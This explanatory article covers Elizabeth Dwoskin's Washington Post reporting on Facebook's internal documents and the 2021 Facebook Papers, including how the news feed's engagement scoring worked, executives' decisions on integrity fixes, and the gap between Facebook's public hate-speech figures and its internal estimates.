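# Elizabeth Dwoskin's reporting on Facebook's internal research and the 2021 Facebook Papers

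## Elizabeth Dwoskin, the leaked documents and how they were reported

Elizabeth Dwoskin is the Silicon Valley correspondent of The Washington Post. Between June 2020 and November 2021, she and several colleagues published a series of stories about Facebook that drew on internal company documents and interviews with current and former employees. The stories cover how Facebook's software chose what people saw and searched for hate speech, what the company's researchers found, and what senior executives did about it. Some of the documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager whose disclosures in the autumn of 2021 became known as the Facebook Papers. The Post received others separately and earlier. Facebook changed its company name to Meta on 28 October 2021, after all but the last of these stories had been published.

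Dwoskin started at the Post on 21 March 2016, after reporting on data and algorithms at The Wall Street Journal. She had studied sociocultural anthropology at Columbia University and taken a master's degree at its journalism school. According to the Post's hiring memo, which Talking Biz News published, she investigated slum landlords for the Village Voice and worked at Bloomberg Businessweek before spending two and a half years at the Journal. Her subjects there included sensors that tracked shoppers through their phones and the ways programmers' biases enter software. Her Post biography, which accompanies a November 2021 story on hate speech by Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg, calls her the Journal's first full-time beat reporter on AI and the impact of algorithms.

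### How a ranked feed works

Facebook's news feed does not simply show posts in the order in which people write them. When someone opens the site, software gathers the posts that could appear, predicts how likely this particular person is to react to each one, and sorts them by the result. Engagement is the collective name for the reactions that the company can count, such as likes, comments, shares and clicks. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

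score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

From 2018 Facebook's main score for ranking posts was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. It counted comments for more than likes, according to *The case against Mark Zuckerberg* (2021), a Post story by Dwoskin, Tory Newmyer and Shibani Mahtani that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10. A holiday photograph with a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A quarrelsome post about immigration with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so it ranks higher even if nobody at the company prefers quarrels.

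Other employees, known as integrity staff, study harms such as hate speech and misinformation and look for ways to reduce them. One such team, Civic Integrity, had about 200 people, including Haugen, and dealt with elections and civic life. Much of this work relies on software that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and someone has to choose how sure the software must be before it acts. Lowering that threshold catches more hate speech but also produces more false positives, which are legitimate posts that the software or a human moderator wrongly treats as violations. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, described Black users who avoided typing the word "white" because Facebook's systems so often took down their posts about racism.

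Facebook also kept some restrictions in reserve for emergencies such as a contested election. These restrictions, which Facebook called break-the-glass measures, slow the spread of content for a limited time. One measure from the 2020 election season cut the number of invitations a group administrator could send from 100 to 30, according to *Inside Facebook, Jan. 6 violence fueled anger, regret over missed warning signs*, a Washington Post story by Timberg, Dwoskin and Albergotti (2021).

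### From Haugen to the regulator, Congress and the press

Haugen had worked at Google and Pinterest before she joined Facebook in 2019. On 2 December 2020, Facebook's head of integrity told staff that the company was dividing Civic Integrity's responsibilities among other teams. Early that month, Haugen met Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal, on a hiking trail in Oakland. Ben Smith, then the media columnist of The New York Times, described their dealings in a column that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Haugen said she "auditioned" Horwitz for a while and picked him partly because he was less sensationalistic than the alternatives. He had also written about Hindu nationalism on Facebook in India, which interested her. She gave him tens of thousands of pages, and on 13 September 2021 the Journal began publishing a series based on them, The Facebook Files.

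The documents also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator that polices what listed companies tell investors. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, filed the complaints, as Hendrix (2021) reported in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*. It had filed at least eight by early October, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, and Popovich (2022), in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*, reported two more the following February. An SEC complaint has to allege that a company misled investors about something important, not just that hate speech hurts people. Haugen's lawyers therefore accused Facebook of "material misrepresentations and omissions", which gave them a reason to compare Facebook's internal research with its public statements. Dwoskin, Newmyer and Mahtani counted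 at least 20 references in the complaints to public statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive.

Haugen revealed her name on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October 2021 and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later. Her lawyers meanwhile removed the names of Facebook users and lower-level employees from copies of the filings and gave them to Congress, as an Associated Press explainer in the Los Angeles Times, *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (2021), describes. The Post and the other newspapers read these redacted copies.

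### Seventeen newsrooms and a broken embargo

On 7 October Haugen offered the redacted files to a group of reporters over a video call. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm founded by former Obama official Bill Burton, managed the process. Horwitz and two of his editors were also on the call. One of the editors remarked that it was "a little awkward", and the three left before it ended. The files went out on 10 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). Seventeen American outlets took part, including the Post, The New York Times, CNN and the Associated Press (AP), and a parallel group worked in Europe. By its own account, AP led the coordination of the American side. The Journal did not join, although the explainer in the Los Angeles Times lists it as a member.

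The group, whose Slack channel was called "Apparently we're a consortium now", was only a loose consortium. Members shared the documents, a publication date and some briefings, but each did its own reporting, as AP's text in The Columbian makes clear. By contrast, members of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which ran the Panama Papers, spend years on a project and must upload whatever they uncover for everyone else to use. Michael Hudson, a senior editor there, told Axios, in *Too big to cover alone* (2021), that such a hasty effort could not produce deep global reporting, though he saw value in newsrooms judging the material separately. When several newspapers quote the same Facebook study, they confirm that the study exists and that the quotation is accurate, but they have not tested its finding again.

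Under the terms, the outlets would hold their stories until 7 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 25 October. They could not show Facebook the documents, and could ask it for comment only in the last few days before publication. Documents an outlet already had were exempt. Some outlets contacted the company anyway, and on 18 October its communications chief, John Pinette, publicly complained of "an orchestrated 'gotcha' campaign".

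The embargo failed on Friday 22 October, and accounts of the failure differ in emphasis. Axios reported that the Journal, which was not party to the embargo, published a story on Facebook's role in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that the group then released its members from the embargo on the same material. Smith's column describes more friction. According to Smith, a Times reporter told the group that the paper would publish an article on the run-up to the riot, using documents it had held before the group existed, and NBC News, annoyed, broke the embargo in response. The Post's January 6 story is time-stamped 7:36 that evening. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer told The Fine Print for *The End of the Facebook Papers Consortium* that someone deleted the Slack channel four days later, about twenty minutes after new members had said hello.

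Several journalists disliked the consortium arrangement. Alex Kantrowitz, whose newsletter Big Technology joined late, called for the group to disband in Nieman Lab's *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it* (2021), because he thought the public should read the documents too. The media writer Mathew Ingram thought the embargo and the handful of gatekeepers almost invited a feeding frenzy. Reporters in India, the Middle East and South America, which Haugen had named as the places most in danger, had no access at first. Gizmodo, a technology site, passed material to some of them on its own. It also set up a committee of outside experts to review the more than 1,300 documents and began to put them online in batches, including 28 published in April 2022 on the 2020 election and the Capitol riot.

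### Which stories came from which documents

Only part of Dwoskin's reporting belongs to the Facebook Papers. The Washington Post published *Mark Zuckerberg Wanted To Sanction Trump, Then Facebook Did This* (2020), on the rules Facebook made for Donald Trump's posts, more than a year before them. TheWrap's *Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg's Bromance and Our Illusion of Democracy* names the Post story's three writers. Dwoskin was the only writer of *Massive Facebook study on users' doubt in vaccines* (2021), which covers an internal research project. The table adds the later stories.

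| Date | Subject | Authors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Rules for Trump's posts | Dwoskin, Timberg and Romm | Documents the Post obtained; more than a dozen current and former employees, some anonymous |
| 3 December 2020 | Overhaul of hate-speech software | Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly | Documents the Post obtained; interviews with employees, some unnamed |
| 14 March 2021 | Study of doubts about vaccines | Dwoskin | Documents the Post obtained; company statements |
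| 22 October 2021 | January 6 | Timberg, Dwoskin and Albergotti | Haugen's files; other documents the Post obtained; interviews, many anonymous |
| 25 October 2021 | Zuckerberg's decisions | Dwoskin, Newmyer and Mahtani | Haugen's files; more than a dozen former employees, some anonymous |
| November 2021 | Rejected plan for hate-speech software | Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg | Mainly documents only the Post obtained; anonymous interviews; Haugen's files for figures on Black users |

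The first three stories predate Haugen's disclosures, and the Post did not name whoever supplied the documents. This slightly weakens the suspicion that everything known about Facebook's research came through one person. It does so less than six stories might suggest, because the December 2020 and November 2021 articles concern the same internal project, and the second mostly fills in the history of the first.

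### What the documents can establish

An internal study is good evidence of what Facebook's staff measured, how they interpreted it and what they proposed, but it has the weaknesses of any working paper. The vaccine study sorted American users into 638 segments, but the documents did not show how Facebook drew the boundaries, and the researchers called the work "very early". Dwoskin and colleagues warned that the time frame for one striking figure in the November 2021 story was unclear. A reader also cannot tell from a leaked document how typical it is. Over 60,000 employees could read posts on the company's internal message system, and nobody outside the company knows how many studies exist beyond the more than 1,300 leaked documents, or what those studies found.

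Documents are even weaker evidence of what an executive thought. For the June 2020 story, the Post obtained a paper by Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president for policy, that listed four ways to deal with a video in which Trump called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. One of them would have loosened the hate-speech rules for everybody. The paper proves that somebody wrote the option down, but a spokesman said that the company never seriously considered it, and Bickert said she did not recall the document. Zuckerberg's views rarely appear in Haugen's files. Former employees told the Post that he passed decisions through a small inner circle, so to learn his reasons the reporters depended on people who had been in the room or had heard from someone who was. Several of those people asked for anonymity, so the Post's readers, unlike its reporters, cannot know who they were or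 question them.

Facebook generally answered that the reporting took documents out of context. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the case against Zuckerberg rested on "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context". The documents were selected, since Haugen chose what to copy, but Facebook held all the rest and could produce a later study or decision that altered the picture, as it sometimes did. When the Post described a set of proposals as emergency measures that Zuckerberg had kept in reserve, Lever replied that they were not, and that the company had adopted them across several categories of content. The Post printed her correction. Facebook was less forthcoming about January 6. Timberg and colleagues noted that it had turned down its own Oversight Board's recommendation to study how its policies contributed to the violence. However, the newsrooms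 never let Facebook see the files, which must have made it harder to answer precisely. The Columbia Journalism Review conceded that the stories do not cover all of Facebook's operations and asked how they could, given the company's size.

Facebook had a stronger point about method when it objected that the Journal's reporting on teenagers and body image used research that could not show cause. "They are totally correct," Horwitz said in The Harvard Gazette's *Exploring the dark, puzzling inner workings of Facebook*, before adding that the research was still "the company's best understanding of reality". That is a sound reply on the question of what Facebook knew, but it does not settle whether Facebook caused the harm or show that a particular executive received a given study. Gizmodo's archive now lets anyone check part of Haugen's cache for missing context, but not the documents that only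 the Post obtained.

*The Facebook Papers Are a Big Fat Nothingburger* (Soave, 2021), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticised the press instead, arguing that the articles of 25 October did not support their own headlines. Soave's first example was the Post's "Insiders say Facebook's CEO chose growth over safety". He attributed the hostility to journalists' resentment of a company that had upset their industry, and thought it inconsistent for outlets to blame Facebook both for censoring dissidents in Vietnam and for removing too little in America. His criticism of the Post's headline has some merit, because "chose growth over safety" is a claim about motive, for which the documents offer the least evidence, and the headline relies heavily on the words "insiders say". His account of Vietnam, though, accepts what the Post reported and disputes only whether Zuckerberg decided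 wrongly. The Post was also contrasting Zuckerberg's public devotion to free speech with what he agreed to in a lucrative market, which is a narrower complaint than a demand for more or less censorship. The stories' more modest claims, that staff tested a change, recorded its effect and saw executives turn it down, could be true even if the headline were not, and each depends on the documents and witnesses behind it.

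## How the feed's engagement target shaped which fixes were adopted

Dwoskin, Newmyer and Mahtani learned from documents and interviews that in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg ordered Facebook's teams to raise "time spent", the minutes each user spends on the service, by 10 per cent a year. In 2018 Zuckerberg set a new target, meaningful social interactions (MSI), which a former executive called his "north star". Before adopting a proposed change, Facebook studied how it would affect metrics like these. Executives considering a plan to slow the spread of misinformation therefore had an estimate of how much it would reduce engagement.

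Zuckerberg presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice that he expected to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and he cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for them than talking to friends. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal story based on Haugen's files, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in training videos and memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. Time spent fell after the change, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

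### How a post with fewer likes can win

Under the point system that Hagey and Horwitz describe, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Dwoskin's Post colleagues Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, give matching values for the early period, when an emoji reaction counted as five likes and a reply as up to 30.

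Here are two invented posts, scored with those weights and without the multipliers:

| | Points each | Birthday photograph | Attack on a town's mask rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 (120 points) | 30 (30 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 4 (20 points) | 10 (50 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 (60 points) | 8 (240 points) |
| Total | | 200 points | 320 points |

The attack scores higher with a quarter as many likes. It would still win by 270 points to 180 if emoji reactions were worth no points, because most of its score comes from eight people arguing in the comments. The real feed uses predictions of these responses, but the arithmetic is similar.

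A high score also spread a post beyond its author's friends. Dwoskin, Newmyer and Mahtani report that the software put posts with many comments into the feeds of people who did not know the original poster. One component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A friend's reshare could therefore appear in your feed partly because strangers were likely to argue about it later.

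In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in half a year, but political parties also told Facebook's researchers that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the algorithm. Parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own negative posts, but similar complaints came from Spain, Taiwan and India.

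The best-known weight is the one for the "angry" emoji. Ranking compares individual posts, so it matters where the angry reactions fell, and in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found them much more often on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. The weight's overall effect is easy to exaggerate, however. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, correctly objected that every emoji reaction had the same value and that people used "love" far more often. Merrill and Oremus cite weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points per emoji, anger would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from those three sources.

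Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Staff had been proposing something similar since July 2019. Since activity held steady, engagement does not explain very well why Facebook kept the harmful weight for more than another year. A staff member said executives rejected the earlier version because they were wary of treating emotions differently. Some colleagues had also defended anger as a normal human emotion that protest movements need.

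Even when the integrity staff won an argument, the feed's scoring system could make the resulting fix ineffective. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook usually demoted a bad post by halving its score, which would leave a billion-point post with half a billion points, still enough to put it at the top of anyone's feed.

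### The April 2020 review

The clearest account of engagement influencing a particular decision comes from April 2020, when Anna Stepanov presented Zuckerberg with proposals to reduce hate speech, nudity, graphic violence and misinformation. Stepanov led a team working on these problems and reported his answers to colleagues. According to Dwoskin, Newmyer and Mahtani, researchers had spent months revising the proposals with their managers, and nine survived. For each one, data scientists added a row showing its effect on three things Zuckerberg was known to care about: free speech, Facebook's public image and meaningful social interactions (MSI).

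One proposal would have limited the boost for posts that people were likely to reshare, because long chains of reshares were correlated with misinformation. In early tests, the limit reduced coronavirus misinformation by up to 38 per cent. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," Stepanov wrote. She added that Zuckerberg was willing to test it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

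Another proposal was to lower the threshold at which software acted on hate speech, nudity and other banned material. Facebook called the extra posts this would catch "probable violating content", and the researchers thought the change might reduce such material by as much as 17 per cent. The main drawback was false positives. Zuckerberg was more receptive to this proposal, although the Post understood from the documents that he would accept it only as a break-the-glass, or emergency, measure. He ruled out limiting in advance the reach of accounts that software predicted would spread misinformation or hate.

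Facebook disputed the emergency label. Lever said the company had applied the "probable violating" proposals to graphic violence, nudity and pornography, and hostile speech, and had later adopted the reshare change in full for political and health content.

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook removed the downstream boost for civic and health content in the spring of 2020, and that Stepanov was asking to extend the change to everything else. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list an internal launch announcement for those two categories from the same year. Because coronavirus misinformation is health content, the 38 per cent figure describes a benefit Facebook later got, at least where its software recognised a post as being about health. Using that figure to measure what Zuckerberg refused would therefore overestimate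 the loss. He declined to apply the change to all other posts, and neither newspaper gives a figure for what that would have achieved.

The wider refusal still mattered because a category-by-category fix depends on software sorting posts correctly, whereas a change to the formula works on a false rumour in any category and any language. Facebook evidently regarded such changes as effective, because it kept working on them for emergencies. The internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a one-month trial in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence, excluding the United States. The trial compared three ways to reduce inflammatory posts: limiting the speed of reshares, limiting the depth of reshare chains and removing the downstream boost. Each method was to apply to 1 per cent of users, with another 1 per cent as a control group.

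The evidence fits a narrower claim than the Post's case that Zuckerberg chose growth over safety. Executives accepted lower engagement for particular subjects and countries but resisted it for the feed as a whole. Stepanov's sentence about MSI is her paraphrase of Zuckerberg's position at one meeting, though she wrote it for colleagues who would act on it and had no reason to embellish. Other records also support the Post's case. Before the 2020 election, Facebook capped group invitations at 100 a day, which incidentally slowed QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers believed Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. Facebook lifted the cap because of a "significant regression on Group growth", according to an internal report quoted in Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*. But growth wasn't the only consideration. Facebook had adjusted the 2018 feed overhaul after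 objections from Joel Kaplan, its head of global public policy, and Zuckerberg worried a good deal about false positives.

By August 2021 the company had changed its approach somewhat, announcing wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

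### "Carol's Journey to QAnon"

Facebook also recommends pages and groups that users don't follow, using different software. In July 2019 a Facebook researcher tested these recommendations with an invented user, "Carol", a conservative mother in North Carolina. The account first followed a few mainstream or verified pages, such as those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump, and then followed what Facebook suggested. Within a day the suggested pages had become polarizing, and within two days they included conspiracy theories. Facebook first suggested a QAnon page on the fifth day, according to The Washington Post story about January 6 by Timberg, Dwoskin and Albergotti. Facebook took little action against QAnon for another 13 months.

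The "Carol" test showed that a short route from Fox News to QAnon existed, but not how many real conservative mothers took it. CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* explains that the researcher engaged with the material that Facebook offered. Most people ignore most suggestions. Vice describes several new accounts rather than one, which makes a fluke less likely but still doesn't show how many real users took the route. Facebook told NBC News that this was "a study of a hypothetical user" and that it had since stopped recommending political groups.

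The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) tested the second half of that answer on real people. The Markup, a news site that runs its own data investigations, had a panel of volunteers who shared what Facebook showed them. In January 2021 it found that Facebook was still recommending political groups despite a promise to Congress. Internal records later explained part of the failure. Some lists of recommendations were refreshed only every 24 to 48 hours, and a group dropped off the list of political groups if it went seven days without posting about politics. Facebook replied to a later Markup report that the groups in question made up just 0.2 per cent of all group recommendations to the panel. That can still mean many people on a site with nearly three billion users, but the panel at least gives a total to compare against, which "Carol" does not.

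### Engagement with misinformation, and its reach

Seven weeks before the Facebook Papers stories, Dwoskin (2021) reported on an outside study in *Misinformation on Facebook got six times more clicks than factual news*. Researchers at New York University and the Université Grenoble Alpes used public data rather than leaked documents, sorting 2,551 Facebook pages of news publishers by their ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. From August 2020 to January 2021, publishers known for misinformation received six times as many likes, shares and other interactions as trustworthy ones. Misinformation had this advantage on both the far left and the far right, but there was much more of it on the right, and misinformation publishers received 68 per cent of all engagement with far-right pages.

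Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne answered that engagement "should not be confused with how many people actually see it". He was right that engagement and reach differ. A post that 1,000 people see and 60 react to has six times the engagement of a post that 10,000 people see and 10 react to, but a tenth of the reach. The researchers had used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that counted likes and shares but not views. Facebook did not release view counts to researchers, so it was criticising the study for lacking data that only Facebook had. A month earlier, it had also cut off the accounts of the lead researcher, Laura Edelson, citing privacy problems with a separate project on political advertising.

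Engagement also affects reach, because the ranking software shows posts that get more engagement to more people. Edelson thought that Facebook amplified misinformation because it did well with users, not because the company preferred one side. However, the study cannot separate users' reactions from Facebook's amplification. Readers who seek out a hyperpartisan page might react to its posts just as eagerly in a feed with no ranking. The ratings also apply to whole publishers, so an accurate story from an unreliable page counts as misinformation.

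González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) later provided better data on how individual posts spread. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, they traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Misinformation travelled more slowly than other content and depended on a small number of very active users passing it along in long chains, while most other content spread outwards from large pages. These findings are good support for the idea behind the April 2020 proposal, because a limit on deep reshares would mainly affect the long chains that misinformation relied on.

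### Does ranking polarize people?

Zuckerberg told a House hearing in March 2021 that it was "not at all clear from the evidence or research" that social networks polarize people. According to Rev's *Mark Zuckerberg Opening Statement Transcript*, he added that polarization was rising in America before social networks existed and is stable or falling in many other countries that use them. Dwoskin, Newmyer and Mahtani contrast his statement with the work of Facebook's own researchers, who had "repeatedly found" that social networks do polarize people. The contrast fairly describes what people inside the company believed, but the party interviews and the "Carol" report concern what parties posted and what Facebook recommended. Political scientists usually define polarization as how far apart people's opinions are, or how much they dislike the other party, and a feed could become nastier without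 changing either.

Facebook and outside academics ran the largest experiments on that question during the 2020 election, and the results appeared in 2023. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook. An employee had already observed the same effect of a chronological feed in a 2018 internal presentation, described by Cameron and colleagues. The users saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their opinions and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

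*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), a companion experiment by the same lead authors, tested something close to an extreme form of the April 2020 proposal by removing every reshared post from some users' feeds. Those users saw less news from untrustworthy sources, but they also clicked and reacted less, so the trade-off that worried Zuckerberg was real. They also knew less about the news and were no less polarized.

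Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had its emergency election measures in force for part of the experiment, and that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter after they began. The comparison group was therefore using an unusually cautious version of the feed. The random assignment remains sound, and the experiment shows what happened when people left the feed of late 2020. But it is a poor guide to the feed of 2018 or 2019, which Facebook's researchers had complained about, or to the feed after the company lifted many of the measures before January 6.

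Experiments on individuals also miss the effect that the Polish party described. If a party writes angrier posts because ranking rewards them, people with chronological feeds see those posts too, so comparing them with people who have ranked feeds will not reveal the harm.

Two later field experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found effects without the company's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, warmer for those who saw less hostility and colder for those who saw more. The change was small, but it came quickly and from reordering alone. This suggests that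 the kind of content a ranking formula promotes matters more than whether the feed uses one.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya, assigned almost 5,000 users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and somewhat more conservative on current political questions, though not more hostile to the other party. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. X's formula promotes different things from Facebook's, but the Facebook users in the 2020 experiments had also spent years with a ranked feed before it was switched off. The lack of change in their attitudes over three months is therefore little evidence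 of how the ranking had already affected them.

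## What Facebook measured and what it told the public

Facebook published figures every quarter on how much hate speech it removed. The Post's story about Zuckerberg, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, compared one of those figures with internal research. It reported that Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook "removes 94 percent of the hate speech it finds", while the company's own researchers estimated that it removed less than 5 per cent of the hate speech on the site. A list of takeaways in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) repeated the comparison.

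Zuckerberg told Senator Jacky Rosen at a hearing on 28 October 2020 that Facebook now proactively identified about 94 per cent "of the hate speech we end up taking down", according to her office's *Rosen Transcript Following Questioning of Facebook, Twitter, and Google CEOs*. That matches the company's reports. AdExchanger gives 95 per cent for the second quarter of 2020, and B&T's *How Will Facebook's New Algorithm Police Hate Speech?* gives 94.7 per cent for later that year. The Post's wording turned his statement about how Facebook found the posts it removed into one about how many it removed.

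Zuckerberg's answer was also confusing. He gave the starting point as "about 20% of the hate speech on the service", so a listener could easily have thought he meant a rise from 20 to 94 per cent of all hate speech. But in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Guy Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president for integrity, gives the first published figure as 23.6 per cent of the content that Facebook removed.

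### Three ways to count hate speech

The 94 per cent figure is a proactive rate, which is the share of the content Facebook acted on that it found before any user reported it. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 50, 47 of which its software found first, the proactive rate is 94 per cent and the removal rate is 5 per cent. If Facebook then stopped reading users' reports, it would remove only those 47 posts, and its proactive rate would rise to 100 per cent even though it removed less hate speech.

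Facebook preferred a third measure, prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, put it at 0.03 per cent for hate speech, or 3 views in 10,000. The invented posts would match that rate if they drew 3,000 of 10 million views.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example | What it hides |
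|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Found first by the company ÷ all removed | 47 ÷ 50 = 94% | Everything that stays up |
| Removal rate | Removed ÷ all hateful posts | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% | How many people saw each post |
| Prevalence | Views of hateful posts ÷ all views | 3,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.03% | Who saw the posts and how vicious they were |

Facebook published the first and third of these but not the second. The estimates of the removal rate come from Haugen's files. One document quoted by CBS News gives "an optimistic estimate" that Facebook deleted less than 5 per cent of hate speech. Gizmodo describes a September 2019 post in which an employee estimated the rate at about 2 per cent and expected it to reach no more than 10 to 20 per cent without a major change of strategy. The employee blamed complicated rules and the subtlety of language, which made it easy both to miss hate speech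 and to remove innocent posts. These estimates are rough because undetected hate speech cannot be counted.

Haugen's lawyers based an SEC complaint on the gap. Its title, quoted in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, contrasts proactive removal of "over 90% of identified hate speech" with removal of as little as 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech. The complaint asserted that Facebook's records proved the company's statements false. *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem*, an essay otherwise very critical of the company, rejects that assertion. The essay is right, because both figures can be accurate at once.

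Facebook's defence was that removal is only one of its tools. Rosen said that when the software is unsure about a post, it can show the post to fewer people or stop recommending the group it came from. Halving the audience of the 1,000 invented posts would cut prevalence to 0.015 per cent without removing any more posts. Rosen also conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and Zuckerberg had told the senator in the same exchange that companies should be judged on how many people see harmful content. But Facebook had estimates of what it was missing and chose not to publish them alongside the proactive rate, which sounded like near-total success.

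Prevalence also makes a large number look small. When Facebook first published it, in November 2020, the figure was about one view in 1,000. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, calculated that this could mean as many as 10 billion views of hate speech a week, according to Fortune (2020). Facebook replied that nobody should use the figure to make assumptions about the average user's experience. But a worldwide average also reveals little about the experience of somebody who gets abuse every day, or about a country where the software works badly. In Afghanistan, the rate of action against hate speech was "worryingly low", according to an internal study quoted in one of Haugen's complaints.

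### The "worst of the worst" project

None of these measures records whom the hate speech attacks. Facebook's staff had studied the experience of Black users since at least 2017, when an outside firm interviewed people in their homes in New York, Washington and Charlotte for a study called Project Vibe. Mark Luckie, a former manager who took part, told Dwoskin and colleagues that the results "reflected so negatively on Facebook" that the company did not want them circulated. Facebook said it shared the analysis more broadly in 2020 and eventually followed up on many of the proposals. In the meantime, Rashad Robinson of the civil rights group Color of Change was told that his complaints were isolated incidents, and he recalled Facebook's representatives asking, "Do you have data to support that?"

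In 2019, researchers on a larger project called "worst of the worst", or WoW, asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech by how harmful they were. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. The researchers expected executives to suspect a liberal bias, so they also visited self-identified White conservatives in Southern states, whose answers were much the same. In users' own complaints, 55 per cent of the content they reported as most harmful was aimed at Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

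Dwoskin and colleagues reported that, according to a document from April 2020, roughly 90 per cent of the "hate speech" subject to takedowns consisted of contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at White people and men. It is unclear exactly which posts the figure covers, or over what period. It probably describes a narrower set than all hate-speech removals, perhaps posts that software deleted with no human review. When Facebook later stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about White people, men and Americans, deletions fell by about 10,000 a day. Yet in the second quarter of 2020 Facebook found 3.3 million hateful posts on Instagram alone, about 36,000 a day, and the total for the main site was several times larger. If nine-tenths of all those removals had concerned White people and men, deletions should have fallen by much more.

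The researchers gave several reasons for the imbalance. Facebook's rules were "race-blind", so "White people are stupid" counted the same as a racist or antisemitic slur. The software also concentrated on common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" rather than rarer and more harmful attacks. And Facebook had decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it could not tell an attack from friendly use within a community. That decision was a reasonable way to avoid false positives, but it exempted some of the worst language from automatic removal. The race-blind rules also help explain the takedowns of Black users' posts about racism, which often mentioned White people critically.

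Human moderators did not reliably catch these errors. They had no special training in hate speech, and for privacy reasons Facebook did not let them see the surrounding comments, accompanying photos or the author's profile. From mid-2019, the software could also delete hate speech without sending it to a moderator first.

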